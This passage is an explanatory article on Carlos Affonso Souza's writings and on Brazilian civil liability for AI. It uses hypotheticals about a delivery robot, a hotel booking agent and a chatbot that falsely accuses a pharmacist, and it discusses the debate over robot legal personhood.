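# Carlos Affonso Souza on civil liability for artificial intelligence in Brazil

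## Who is Carlos Affonso Souza, and how does Brazilian law decide who pays for harm?

Carlos Affonso Souza is a Brazilian legal scholar who has written since 2018, mostly with co-authors, about civil liability for artificial intelligence. Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. Souza teaches civil and digital law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) and is a director of the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio). According to a World Economic Forum profile, he is also a visiting professor at the University of Ottawa, is affiliated with Yale Law School's Information Society Project, and sits on the executive committee of a network of more than 100 internet research centres. RioMarket's shorter profile, *Carlos Affonso Souza*, lists a column for the news site UOL and a partnership in a law firm.

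### The writings

In order of date, the texts that bear on AI and liability are these:

- October 2018: *Inteligência Artificial & Regulação*, Souza's slides for a hearing at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. They make eight points about the role of regulation in the future of AI.
- Late 2018: Doneda, Mendes and colleagues (2018), in *Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal*, an article by Danilo Doneda, Laura Schertel Mendes, Souza and Norberto Andrade in the journal *Pensar*. It deals with harm, discrimination, data ethics and electronic personhood (the proposal to give autonomous robots a legal personality of their own).
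- 2019: "Sobre os ombros de robôs? A Inteligência Artificial entre fascínios e desilusões" ("On the shoulders of robots? Artificial intelligence between fascination and disillusion"), a chapter with Jordan Vinicius de Oliveira in Frazão and Mulholland's *Inteligência Artificial e Direito* (2019). Its subject is the hopes and fears that surround AI.
- 2020: a chapter with Vinicius Padrão on liability for AI. Ribeiro (2022), in a dissertation on the same subject, cites the two for the view that the science-fiction idea of AI has had a far from negligible effect on law.
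- 2025: a chapter on liability that Souza wrote alone.

Unlike the other works, the 2019 chapter by Souza and Oliveira is useful for Souza's general attitude to AI but is not a source for a theory of who pays for harm. The book's subtitle includes "ethics, regulation and responsibility", and its second part covers the liability of those who create and use AI, but this chapter is in the first part, which is about understanding the technology. Souza and Oliveira consider whether the glass is half full or half empty for AI in health, security, work, justice, transport and sexual relations, and they argue for a balanced view that draws on the history of earlier technologies.

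### Two routes in the Civil Code

A person seeking compensation in Brazil will normally start from the Civil Code of 2002, which has two main routes, one that requires proof of fault and one that does not.

The fault route joins two articles. In the text that the Câmara dos Deputados (2002) publishes, Article 186 defines an unlawful act: a person commits one who, by a voluntary act or omission, negligence or imprudence, violates a right and causes harm to someone else. The harm may be "exclusively moral", which covers distress as well as broken bones and lost money. Article 927 then obliges whoever causes harm by an unlawful act to repair it. (Article 187 adds the abuse of a right, such as using it in a way that plainly exceeds the limits of good faith.) Under the ordinary rule the victim therefore has to prove four things:

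1. the defendant did something, or failed to do something;
2. the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly;
3. the victim suffered harm;
4. the conduct caused the harm.

Brazilian lawyers call this *responsabilidade subjetiva*, or fault-based liability. Carelessness tends to be the hardest part to prove, because the defendant usually holds the evidence of it (maintenance records, test results, internal emails).

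The other route is the sole paragraph of Article 927, the risk clause, which imposes a duty to repair harm "regardless of fault" in two situations. The first is any case that a statute specifies. The second is broader and applies when an activity that the defendant normally carries out implies, "by its nature", risk to the rights of others. This is strict liability, or *responsabilidade objetiva*. The victim must still prove harm and causation and, in the second situation, persuade the judge that the activity is risky. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, so a defendant who took every sensible precaution is still liable.

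The Code has no list or threshold for deciding which activities are risky by nature, and almost any activity can hurt somebody. Aguiar, writing on the scope of the clause, calls it an open legal concept and notes that a judge may classify an activity as risky in a particular case. So a victim can file a claim without knowing whether they will have to prove fault, and a company can start a business without knowing which standard it will face.

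The risk clause was one of only two relevant innovations that the 2002 Code made to the civil liability rules of the 1916 Code, according to a document from the Senado Federal, the upper house. The other was a power to reduce compensation. The document also says that Brazilian professors teach civil liability from scholarship and court decisions, and not from the Code at all. That is a reformer's complaint and probably a little overstated, but it is a fair warning against predicting a result from the Code's text alone. A separate Senado Federal text proposes a new Article 927 that would make people liable for a "technology" subordinate to them, as well as for animals and things. Article 936 of the present Code makes an animal's owner or keeper pay for harm unless they prove the victim's fault or force majeure, but the Code has no equivalent rule for machines that act on their own.

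Two narrower rules in the Civil Code also apply even if the person who pays was not at fault. Article 931 makes businesses liable for harm from the products they put into circulation, subject to special laws. Articles 932 and 933 make employers liable for what their employees do in the course of their work.

The amount of compensation depends on the extent of the harm (Article 944). A judge may lower it if the fault was slight and the harm enormous, or if the victim was partly to blame (Article 945). If several people caused the harm, Article 942 makes them jointly liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. The general time limit for these claims is three years.

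### The Consumer Code

The Consumer Protection Code of 1990 is older than the Civil Code and more favorable to the victim in most accidents involving a commercial product. ALECE's *Código de Defesa do Consumidor* (2026), an edition from the state legislature of Ceará, reproduces the federal text.

Its definitions are broad. A supplier is any person or company, Brazilian or foreign, that makes, imports, distributes or sells products or provides services. A product may be "material or immaterial", which could include software. A service is any paid activity offered on the consumer market, except employment.

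Article 12 makes the manufacturer, producer, builder and importer of a product liable, regardless of fault, for harm caused by defects in its design, manufacture, assembly or presentation, or by insufficient or inadequate information about its use and risks. A product is defective when it "does not offer the safety" that people may legitimately expect of it. The judge considers how the supplier presented it, the uses and risks that one would reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. A product does not become defective because a better one is released later. The shop that sold a defective product is liable on the same terms in only a few cases, mainly when nobody can identify the manufacturer.

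Article 14 applies nearly the same scheme to services. Providers are liable, even without fault, for defects in the service and for poor information about its risks. A service is again defective if it lacks the safety that consumers can expect, but adopting a new technique does not by itself make it defective. The one exception to strict liability is for independent professionals, such as self-employed doctors or lawyers, who are personally liable only if they are at fault.

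Strict does not mean automatic. The manufacturer or importer escapes by proving any one of three things:

- it did not put the product on the market;
- the product had no defect;
- the consumer or a third party was exclusively to blame.

A service provider also has the last two of these defences. Both articles say that the supplier escapes liability only "when it proves" the defence. The victim has to show the harm and its connection to the product or service, and the supplier then has to show that the product or service was not defective. The word "exclusively" means that the supplier does not have a complete defence just because the victim was merely distracted.

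Article 6 allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant must disprove something the victim would normally have to prove. The judge may do this if the consumer's account is plausible or if the consumer is at a disadvantage in the case. Article 25 forbids contract terms that exclude or weaken the duty to compensate, and makes the producer of a faulty component jointly liable with the firm that built it into a product. The victim must sue within five years of learning of both the harm and who caused it.

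Article 17 also protects people who bought nothing, by treating all victims of the event as consumers "for the purposes of this Section", meaning the rules on accidents in Articles 12 to 17. The judge's general power to reverse the burden of proof is outside that section, so whether it covers a bystander is debatable. The answer matters less because Articles 12 and 14 already require the supplier to prove the absence of a defect.

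### A delivery robot on the pavement

Suppose a company delivers restaurant meals with small wheeled robots built by another firm. One robot swerves on the pavement and knocks down a woman walking home, breaking her wrist. She ordered nothing and has no contract with anyone involved.

If she relies on fault, she has to prove that someone was careless. The delivery company may have skipped a brake check or kept the robots running after reports of earlier collisions, or the manufacturer may have known that a sensor failed in the rain. If an employee was steering the robot remotely without paying attention, she only has to prove the employee's carelessness, and the employer pays under Articles 932 and 933. But if everyone took reasonable care and the robot swerved anyway, her claim fails and she pays her own medical costs.

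Under the risk clause she can ignore all of that. The delivery company runs robots among pedestrians every day, so this is plainly an activity it "normally" carries out. The dispute will be about whether the activity is risky by its nature. She will say that if enough robots share the pavement with people who never agreed to it, some of those people will be knocked down. The company will say that a light robot at walking pace is safer than the motorcycle courier it replaced. Her argument looks stronger the heavier and faster the robot is, but the Code sets no threshold, and two judges could reasonably disagree.

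Under the Consumer Code, she doesn't need to make that argument. The delivery company sells a service on the consumer market, and the accident happened in the course of that service, so Article 17 treats her as a consumer. She can claim against the company under Article 14, and against the manufacturer under Article 12 if the robot itself was defective. People can legitimately expect a pavement robot not to run into them, so an unexplained swerve already gives her a strong case. The two firms must prove that there was no defect, or that someone else was exclusively to blame, such as a passing teenager who kicked the robot into her path. If both firms are liable, she can collect the whole sum from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. On any of the three routes, Article 949 of the Civil Code entitles her to the cost of treatment, her lost earnings until she recovers, and any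 other loss she can prove. If she can no longer do her job, Article 950 adds a pension.

If the robot had instead been moving spare parts between two of the company's own warehouses, her claim under Article 14 of the Consumer Code would be weaker, because it would be hard to identify any service on the consumer market. She could then rely on the risk clause against the operator and on Article 931 against the manufacturer. She does not have to choose between these claims at the outset, because Article 7 of the Consumer Code preserves rights that come from other legislation.

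### The 2018 presentation to the Chamber of Deputies

In his slides from 16 October 2018, Souza makes eight points. The sixth is that the Brazilian legal system "already brings important elements" on liability and data protection. The slide on liability divides these elements into general rules (the Consumer Code and the Civil Code) and specific rules (the Internet Bill of Rights and the data protection law Brazil had adopted that August). It also reproduces Article 19 of the Internet Bill of Rights, which limits platforms' liability for what their users post.

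If the codes already apply to AI, a lawyer with an injured client, or a legislator with a draft bill, should first ask how the present rules would handle the case and only then what is missing. For example, under the heading of consumer law in his slides, Souza asks whether, as personal assistants become more capable, there is a duty to tell people that an automated call involves something non-human. The Consumer Code already gives consumers a right to adequate and clear information about services. The open question is whether that right includes being told this, which is a narrower question than how to regulate AI.

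Souza's sixth point leaves room for new law. It refers only to "important elements", on a slide that doesn't set out a full argument, and the same presentation lists a liability regime that balances innovation and protection among the components of national AI strategies. His seventh point is that regulation can steer AI towards a positive social impact, and his eighth is that this will work only if it is accompanied by a discussion of the ethics that should guide AI. The robot case shows why that discussion is needed, since the woman with the broken wrist can use the codes to work out whom to sue, but they were not written to settle whether a city should want robots on its pavements.

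Brazil still has no general AI statute. According to *AI laws and regulation in Brazil*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the Senate has approved the AI Bill (Bill 2338/2023) and the Chamber of Deputies is reviewing it, while the Civil Code and the Consumer Code govern liability in the meantime. A judge hearing the passer-by's claim today would apply the same two codes that Souza pointed to in 2018.

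## Who answers when an AI system does something nobody foresaw?

Suppose the delivery robot swerved because it had learned, over six months of deliveries, that staying close to the shop fronts saves time, and one evening it hit a woman stepping out of a doorway. No programmer told it to stay close to the shop fronts, and no tester ever saw it do so. The woman's lawyer can identify a firm that designed the learning procedure and a firm that put the robot on the street, but nobody who chose that route.

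Older software raised this problem less often because a person had written the rules it followed. Doneda and colleagues attribute the change to systems that work without pre-set rules and form their own decision patterns from large amounts of data. People still choose the data and the training method, but the rule behind a particular act comes from the training. Ribeiro argues that this weakens the causal link between the initial programming and the harmful act, making it hard to hold the programmer or supplier liable.

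The victim has trouble proving both fault and causation. Carelessness usually means failing to guard against something a sensible person would have foreseen, so a developer who could not have foreseen the act can argue that it was not careless. Ribeiro reads the Civil Code as requiring a direct and immediate link between conduct and harm. The more a system learns after it leaves the developer, the more easily the developer can argue that something else came between its conduct and the harm.

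### Why "emergent behaviour" and not "autonomy"

Doneda and colleagues ask whether it is right to say that a machine made an autonomous decision when nobody expressly foresaw the result. Their answer draws on Ryan Calo, an American legal scholar who in 2015 listed three traits that set robots apart from earlier internet technology: a physical body, the social response they provoke, and emergent behaviour. The third, which is the relevant one here, is a robot's capacity to learn and adapt to circumstances. Calo prefers this term to the usual word, "autonomy", because machines do not yet act with total autonomy. On this view, the important point for the debate is that a robot's behaviour varies with the input it receives from its surroundings.

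The choice of term affects who is blamed. Calling an act autonomous treats the machine as its author and makes the people around it look like bystanders. "Emergent behaviour" describes a machine reacting to its surroundings in a way its makers did not predict, which leaves open who built it to react, who chose the surroundings and who was supposed to monitor it.

The delivery firm may not have foreseen that its robot would keep close to the shop fronts, but it surely knew that the robot would develop some behaviour nobody had tested, since it had paid for one that learns from the street. A court could therefore consider whether the firm was careless in how it limited and monitored the learning, without asking whether anyone predicted this particular behaviour.

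Doneda and colleagues do not go that far. They mention the simple view that people made robots, so robots only carry out earlier commands, but add that the law will have to advance as the machines' solutions become more complex. They also list the "removal of human responsibility" among the risks of AI, crediting a 2018 paper by Yang and others. The worry is that people will blame the system whenever they can, and that a long chain of designers, suppliers and automated uses will make it harder to hold anyone to account. Calo's term does not prevent this, because a company could just as easily plead that the behaviour "emerged" and was outside its control.

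### Opacity, and decisions that rest on correlation

Opacity differs from unpredictability in that it concerns what the victim or a regulator can find out afterwards, not what the makers could know beforehand. Doneda and colleagues point out that checking whether an algorithm discriminates requires knowing which data went into it or which statistical method it uses, and that trade secrecy may often protect both. The data may also be wrong, since very large collections from many sources are hard to verify. A person whose record contains an error then faces a system that looks objective and is inflexible.

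They also raise an objection that would remain even if companies published everything. Big data analysts look for correlations, not causes. With enough data they can find any number of correlations, so a company may base a decision about a person on irrelevant facts.

The article's German example is SCHUFA, a credit bureau. It had found that consumers who looked up their own scores more often were more likely to default, so it counted a request to see one's own data as a negative factor. People got worse scores just for exercising a legal right. After heavy criticism, the German legislature banned the practice in its 2009 reform of the federal data protection law.

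In the American example, taken from the *Financial Times*, a credit card company cut a successful black businessman's limit from $10,800 to $3,800. Its letter to him explained that he had recently made purchases at many shops whose customers had poor credit histories. Doneda and colleagues call this discrimination by proxy. They argue that race was not a direct input but "certainly" came in indirectly, through an apparently harmless fact about where he shopped. That is plausible, though "certainly" is a bit strong. The letter proves that the company judged him by other customers' credit histories, but a court would want evidence on whether the choice of shops also tracked race.

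Both stories are better evidence about correlation than about secrecy. Each can be explained in one sentence, and the cardholder could complain because the company had told him in a letter why it lowered his limit. Without that letter, he would have seen only the lower limit. Unless a judge reversed the burden of proof, he would have had to prove what the company did wrong without knowing what it did.

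Doneda and colleagues also don't suggest that either system malfunctioned. They borrow from the German jurist Gabriele Britz the idea of "injustice by generalisation", in which a model is right about a group but wrong about an unusual member of it. Their example is a person who lives in a poor district and earns more than the neighbours but gets the neighbours' credit rating. A lawyer who searches such a system for the error that caused the harm may find none, but the human conduct is easy to find. SCHUFA chose to count those requests, or at least to keep a model that counted them.

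### The person inside the chess machine

Souza and Vinicius Padrão focused on human conduct in a chapter of Tepedino and Silva's *O Direito Civil na era da inteligência artificial* (2020). The chapter's title translates as "Civil liability and the 'new Turks': the role of human conduct in harm related to artificial intelligence".

In a passage that Ribeiro quotes, Souza and Padrão tell the story of the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine that enchanted the courts of Europe. It was a robot-like figure in oriental dress, and a person hidden in its table worked its moves. When the hoax was exposed in 1820, people who had seen in the machine the promise of a technological future were disappointed. Souza and Padrão think that the cinema has given many people today a similar fascination, which "can obscure the correct treatment of the technology" at its present stage.

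The advice to a lawyer is therefore to look for the person behind the AI system. The order of the chapter fits this reading, since Souza and Padrão spend about four pages on recognising the role of human conduct in AI before they turn to three challenges for civil liability. Ribeiro's summary and the chapter's headings establish this theme, but not which liability rule Souza and Padrão would apply to each challenge.

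Unpredictable errors get the most space, again about four pages. The heading refers to "errors" rather than decisions or acts. This may be a small point, but an error implies a standard that somebody set. The book's editors had already questioned unpredictability. In *Desafios da inteligência artificial em matéria de responsabilidade civil*, Tepedino and Silva (2019) put the word in quotation marks, call it "alleged", and treat it as a new version of an old controversy about unforeseeable damage. In general, they argue that lawyers should deal with AI systematically, within existing liability doctrine.

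**New vulnerabilities** come from digitalisation as well as AI, according to the heading. Suppose a stranger hacks the delivery robot and drives it at the passer-by. Human conduct plainly caused her injury, but the stranger has vanished, so she needs to know whether the delivery company secured the robot properly. Looking for the person in the table leads to both the stranger and the company here, and only the company can pay her.

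The discussion of the human factor in discrimination is about a page long. In their 2018 article, Doneda and colleagues develop the idea by explaining that an algorithm trained on a history full of prejudice will reproduce it. In that case, people made the old decisions, and people chose to train on them. But the article also cites a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of adverts for careers in science and engineering, where gender bias can appear because other advertisers compete for young women's attention, which makes advertising to them more expensive. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, and when the cause is a market price, it is difficult to identify whom to sue.

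The analogy with the Mechanical Turk, the chess "machine" with a player hidden inside, is useful for reminding a court that somebody built the machine, exhibited it and profited from it. It works poorly for harm that nobody foresaw, because the hidden player chose every move and knew what it was, and nobody has that control or knowledge over a system that learns. If a claim requires proof that someone foresaw the harm, or should have, the claimant must do more than identify the people behind the system.

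### Does learning break the link to human conduct?

Several Brazilian writers think an AI system may cause harm that cannot be traced to a human act. Coutinho (2022), in *A proteção da vítima de danos causados por uma inteligência artificial*, points out that a system may injure someone without any mechanical or programming fault that explains the accident. As the system learns, the causal relation between its programming and its behaviour grows more distant, until there may be no link between a human act and the loss. Coutinho sets aside the superintelligent machines of films and describes present AI as a tool for specific tasks, so the causation problem remains even if one agrees with Souza and Padrão about science fiction.

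She would reduce what the victim has to prove. Where fault is hard to prove, she would let courts rely on the risk of the activity, although she doesn't think every use of AI is risky. She would also let them presume causation in some cases, such as when the harm has many causes and affects a varied and indeterminate group of people. Like the editors of the 2020 book, she works within existing Brazilian law, which she concludes can already compensate victims. Her objection to an emphasis on human conduct is about what a victim should have to prove.

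Other writers disagree about where to begin. *Responsabilidade civil pelo uso de sistemas de inteligência artificial* (2020) starts from the premise that people develop and use AI to complement human action, which is close to Souza and Padrão's premise. *Desafios para regulação jurídica dos processos decisórios autônomos* attributes the harm to "autonomous decisions" by AI systems in consumer relations, wording that Calo avoids. Ribeiro shares Souza and Padrão's impatience with fantasy, but warns that a law confined to what the technology does today would soon be obsolete.

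Another objection is that there may be too many people in the table. Fonseca (2022), in *Interação ser humano-máquina*, lists what can contribute to a single accident: poor data, how the data was handled, the algorithm's training, a user who ignored instructions, a faulty sensor, and learning that makes the system's acts unpredictable even to its developer. She also cites Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who argue that close interaction between people and machines creates risks that nobody can identify by examining the people and the algorithms separately. If they are right, a court that insists on isolating one person's conduct will sometimes fail.

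Fonseca nevertheless starts from the premise that humans must keep effective control. She reports Filipe Medon's argument that suppliers have a duty to monitor their AI and keep users informed, however unpredictable it is. This seems the best answer to the defence of unpredictability, because if nobody could have known what a system would do, its supplier had more reason to watch it closely.

### Agents that work unsupervised

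The duty to monitor is harder to apply to the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Fonseca reproduces a scale of human involvement that is useful here:

- the system recommends and a person decides;
- the system acts after a person approves;
- the system acts unless a person vetoes it;
- the system acts alone and tells a person afterwards;
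- the system acts alone and tells nobody.

In a hypothetical case, a hotel manager asks an AI agent to tidy up the reservations database over a weekend. On the second night, the agent mistakes two bookings under the same surname for duplicates and cancels one. A family arrives to find no room. The manager did not order the cancellation, the software company did not foresee it, and the agent was working at the bottom of the scale.

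Souza and Padrão's emphasis holds up quite well in this case. The manager let the agent cancel bookings without asking. The software company could have made confirmation the default setting, and one of them could have had somebody read the log on Sunday. Each made a choice about how far down the scale the agent would work, and a court can ask whether that choice was careless, even though none of these people decided to cancel the family's room. As Fonseca notes about cars, the person responsible does not have to be the one in control.

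The emphasis is less convincing if the hotel's agent was dealing with a travel company's agent, and their interaction led to a cancellation that neither would have produced alone. Beckers and Teubner treat the risk from interconnected machines as a separate category. Each firm can show that it tested its own agent, set sensible limits and monitored the results. Joint liability doesn't help on the fault route unless the family first proves that at least one of the firms was careless. Perhaps neither was, in which case the family has neither a room nor a fault-based claim, even though there are people behind both machines.

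## Should a robot be a legal person that pays for the harm it does?

If nobody behind the two booking agents was careless, one option is to let the family sue a machine. The machine would need legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies have legal personality, so they can own bank accounts, owe debts and lose lawsuits. Electronic personhood would extend it to robots.

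Brazilian writers on legal personhood for robots usually start from the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation but did not itself change anyone's liability.

### What the European Parliament wanted, and what it dropped

Doneda and colleagues describe the problem behind the resolution as deciding whether a person hurt by a robot should sue the firm that made it, the firm that programmed it, or a third firm that uses it and deals directly with the consumer. The European Parliament thought that the existing rules were adequate as long as the victim could trace the robot's act to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it. It argued that those rules would no longer identify who had to pay once robots made autonomous decisions. European product liability law didn't solve this problem, because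 the victim still had to prove the damage, the defect, and the link between them.

That last complaint is weaker in Brazil, where the Consumer Code makes the supplier prove that there was no defect.

The European Parliament gave the Commission six options to study:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, as with cars;
- a compensation fund, which would also pay when no insurance did;
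- limited liability for makers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or take out joint insurance;
- one general fund or a separate fund for each category;
- a registration number that lets anyone look up the fund behind a robot;
- "in the long run", the status of electronic persons for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused.

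Personhood is the most tentative item on the list. Elsewhere in the resolution, the European Parliament said that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The annex sets out what the new law should contain. Its liability section calls for compulsory insurance backed by a fund and does not include electronic persons. Parliament also wanted a register of advanced robots, but only for categories where one was necessary. Critics who treat the resolution as a plan to turn robots into persons therefore overstate it a little.

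The definition of a smart robot also requires at least a minor physical support. The hotel's booking agent is only software, so it would not have qualified.

Three years later, the European Parliament dropped the idea. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25, declared that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because harm from AI is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Parliament accepted that tracing a harmful act back to one human decision might be impossible, but thought the law could get round this by making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable. It kept the proposal for compulsory insurance, for operators of high-risk systems. This too was a request to the Commission.

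### The argument of the 2018 article

Doneda and colleagues, writing between the two resolutions, begin with the strongest point in favour of personhood, which is that the law already gives personality to things that are not human. Companies and associations have it, and so does a foundation, which comes into being when somebody sets assets aside. If a set of assets can be a legal person, then perhaps an intelligent robot can be one too.

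The four authors then look at why Europe was considering legal personhood for robots. In their reading, the European debate was about finding a way to compensate victims, and much less about what an intelligent robot is or its general legal status. Personhood is then a means to an end, and one can ask whether other means would work better. They doubt that it is the only way to deal with harm caused by robots, "and perhaps" the best one. They ask its supporters who would manage the robot's assets, and whether a broad form of insurance would not help the victim more efficiently than a new category of legal person.

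The article answers neither question, but the first raises a clear difficulty. Just as a company has directors and a foundation has administrators, a robot would need somebody to hold its money, pay its debts and instruct its lawyer. The owner is the obvious candidate, but would want to keep as little in the robot's account as the law allowed.

They point out that the 2017 resolution itself proposed insurance, along with registration. They conclude that the idea of legal personality for robots came from purely financial concerns. They don't consider this a fatal objection, since such concerns also largely explain why companies and foundations have legal personality.

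They are less opposed to the idea than the two questions suggest. They conclude that giving a robot legal personality, if only so that it has assets to pay for damage, is in their words a solution that is seriously emerging on the horizon. This reads more like a forecast than a recommendation, and it held for two years in the case of the European Parliament.

### Why they think compensation is only part of it

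The four authors are also cautious because robots differ from foundations in ways unrelated to money. They return to two traits from Ryan Calo's list, a robot's body (materiality) and the response it provokes (social value).

A robot has a body, so it can cause kinds of physical harm that don't occur in a purely digital setting, and people notice it more readily than an algorithm choosing their music. People also react to robots, especially humanlike ones, differently from how they react to other goods or to a legal person such as a foundation. Doneda and colleagues think this reaction can make a robot seem to deserve more protection than a mere thing.

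Jack Balkin, an American law professor, replied to Calo that social value needed more thought. He argued that people let a machine take a person's place for a specific function, such as opening a door, driving a car or booking a haircut, rather than simply mistaking it for a human being. He called this a "substitution effect". According to the 2018 article, a robot that could do all of these tasks was still a long way off.

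General-purpose AI has since weakened the point about range, because one system can now do many jobs. I think Balkin's main point still holds in a narrower form, which is that doing a driver's work doesn't by itself mean a machine should take on the driver's liability.

Social value also bears directly on liability. *Robôs como pessoas* (Negri, 2020), an article in the same journal, lists effects that Balkin picked out from Calo's work. One is that the more human a robot looks, the more people blame the robot instead of the person using it. If that is right, calling the robot a person would strengthen a tendency that already benefits its owner.

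Doneda and colleagues are more interested in how people will live with these machines. Their main example is the care robot, which looks after elderly or sick people. They ask whether people have a right not to be cared for by a robot. The question may first arise because people are uncomfortable with non-human company, but they expect it to become urgent as AI makes more diagnoses. Neither a compensation fund nor insurance covering every possible injury would resolve it, since a patient can object to the robot before it has done any damage.

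They also compare robots with animals. Civil lawyers traditionally class animals as things, but France and Portugal now recognise them as "sensitive beings". The four authors ask whether intelligent robots could also leave the category of goods, but they don't answer the question.

The comparison with animals supports electronic personhood less than it may seem to. Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva (2020), in *Pessoa e sujeito de direito*, quote an account of the Portuguese reform under which animals are neither things in the strict sense nor persons. Where no special law exists, the rules on things still apply to animals if compatible with their nature, so an owner can sell a dog or give it away. The new status protects the dog but gives it no assets of its own. In Brazil, if a dog bites someone, its owner or keeper normally pays. Animals are also treated differently from things because they can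 feel, whereas the 2018 article's evidence about robots concerns people's feelings towards them.

### The Brazilian case for robot persons

The fullest Brazilian defence of legal personhood for robots is a 2009 doctoral thesis by Marco Aurélio de Castro Júnior at the Federal University of Bahia, which predates the European resolution and which Doneda and colleagues single out in a footnote. In the passages that Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva quote, Castro Júnior argues that logic would require giving the status of person to any other being found to have the same elements that make humans persons. He adds that the civil codes of Brazil and Portugal no longer attach adjectives to the word "person", which leaves open the possibility of non-human persons. He proposes a graded scheme in which unintelligent robots would remain objects, others would have limited capacity with a human involved in the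 critical decisions, and the most advanced would have the full capacity of an adult.

Gutenberg Pimentel Júnior makes a simpler argument in his 2013 undergraduate dissertation. The law grants legal personality to companies and has never required organic life, so denying a robot that status because of its origin would be unfounded.

This disposes of the objection that robots have no soul, feelings or consciousness. Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva accept as much, because companies have none of these either. They also reject the claim that electronic personhood would insult human dignity, since its purpose is to get human victims paid. But showing that the law *could* make a robot a person does not show that it should, and on that question they side with the critics. Personhood would not guarantee payment, they argue, and compulsory insurance could protect victims without it. They would treat AI as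 a thing for now, while leaving the European idea open for later. (On their account Brazil's list of legal persons is closed, so a judge couldn't add robots to it. Congress would have to.)

They take their most practical objection from the Portuguese scholar Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, who asks how a robot can bear liability when it has no means to pay. Somebody behind the robot would still have to pay.

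### Two critics of personhood

*Dilemas atuais do conceito jurídico de personalidade* (2020) is by Eduardo Nunes de Souza, a different Souza who also teaches civil law at UERJ. He objects to the assumption that making something a person is a way of valuing or protecting it. He argues that legal personality is a technique, justified only when it is necessary for some legally relevant purpose and has at least minimal support in social reality. In his view, the proposals to make AI a legal person are attempts to solve a civil liability problem. Doneda and colleagues had said almost the same two years earlier, but Eduardo Nunes de Souza has much less patience with the wider discussion, because he thinks lawyers are spending time on the dilemmas of 1980s films while more pressing human problems wait.

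Negri criticises the analogy with companies, on which the case for robot persons depends. He says its supporters treat corporate personality as if it had worked without problems. A bank that lends to a company with limited liability can protect itself by renegotiating the terms, but the victims of a mining disaster have no such protection and bear part of the company's risk without having agreed to it. A passer-by knocked down by a robot is in the same position as those victims. Electronic personhood could hide who is responsible and shift the risk from the people who develop robots to bystanders.

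Jacob Turner, who supports robot personality, answers that if engineers hide behind a robot, courts can disregard its personality, as they do when people abuse a company. Negri considers that remedy outdated and unsuitable. It would also be slow, because a victim who had already won against the robot would then have to look for the humans behind it.

Negri's best point is that the law can set money aside for victims, as supporters of personhood want, without inventing a person to own it. Brazilian law already does something similar with the estates of dead people and of bankrupts, which Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva list among the entities that can hold rights and duties without being legal persons. Negri wants different liability rules for different uses, rather than a fund as the main solution, because a surgical robot, a military drone and a companion for the elderly raise different problems.

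### What the victim would collect

Suppose the delivery robot is an electronic person, and it injures the woman on the pavement so badly that she cannot go back to work. A court puts her loss at R$400,000. The robot owns itself, worth R$15,000 if resold, and an account into which the delivery company paid R$20,000 when it registered the robot. The figures are invented, but the proportions seem realistic for a small machine.

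| Who is liable | She collects | She goes without |
|---|---|---|
| The robot alone | R$35,000 | R$365,000 |
| The company, with R$1 million of insurance | R$400,000 | nothing |
| The company, with R$300,000 of insurance | R$300,000 from the insurer and R$100,000 from the company | nothing |
| The same company, now bankrupt with no assets left | R$300,000 | R$100,000 |

A supporter of personhood could reply that the law should make the robot hold more money. The robot would need R$400,000 to cover this one accident. A company with 1,000 robots would then have to set aside R$400 million, almost all of which would sit idle. If the fleet causes one such accident a year, the average annual cost is R$400 per robot, and an insurer could cover it for that sum plus its own costs and profit. This is probably what the four authors meant by calling insurance more efficient.

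The law could instead require the robot to buy insurance. The woman would then get her R$400,000, but the money would come from the policy, which could just as well be in the company's name. She also gains nothing if the robot is liable *in addition to* the company, provided the company can pay. Personhood changes her position mainly when it replaces the company's liability, and then she is worse off unless somebody has given the robot enough money to pay her.

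Insurance has limits too. The European Parliament's 2020 draft regulation capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million for each operation of a high-risk system. If one accident left three people with claims of €1 million each, they would each get about €667,000. This is hard to reconcile with Parliament's 2017 position that a victim's damages for personal injury should not be reduced just because the agent was not human. Parliament also worried that insurers had too little claims data to price the risk, and that operators, if left to the market, would buy the cheapest policy rather than the best.

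The case of the two booking agents is harder for supporters of insurance. An ordinary liability policy pays what the policyholder owes, and under fault-based liability neither firm owes anything if neither was careless. The family would therefore get nothing unless the law made one of the firms liable without fault. An electronic person that had to make good any damage it caused would at least give them something, even if only the few thousand reais in its account. Doneda and colleagues wrote of a "broad" form of insurance, by which they may have meant one that pays even when nobody is at fault, but they didn't say who would buy it or what would trigger payment.

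## When is a company liable for its AI without being at fault?

In October 2025 Souza published a chapter on how far Brazilian law already imposes liability without fault for harm caused by the text a chatbot produces. The hotel family needed the same kind of liability, but for a different kind of harm. The chapter covers Brazil in *"That Violates My Policies"*, a report on AI law and free expression from a project that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The chapter discusses liability mainly under the heading of defamation.

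Suppose that Helena, a pharmacist, applies for a job. The owner of the pharmacy asks a popular chatbot about her, and it answers that she has a 2019 conviction for selling stolen medicine. She has no convictions at all. The owner hires somebody else. (American courts have already received claims like this, including one from a man whom an AI system falsely linked to the storming of the US Capitol.)

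Falsely accusing someone of a crime is itself a crime in Brazil. But Souza thinks criminal penalties are unlikely to apply directly to a chatbot's output, because the offence requires intent and an AI system has none, which leaves civil liability.

### Helena's claims against the provider

If Helena relies on fault, she has to show that the chatbot's provider was careless. Her best evidence would be that the provider ignored complaints about invented convictions, or that it didn't check answers that accuse named people. A provider that had tested and filtered its system with reasonable care would probably win.

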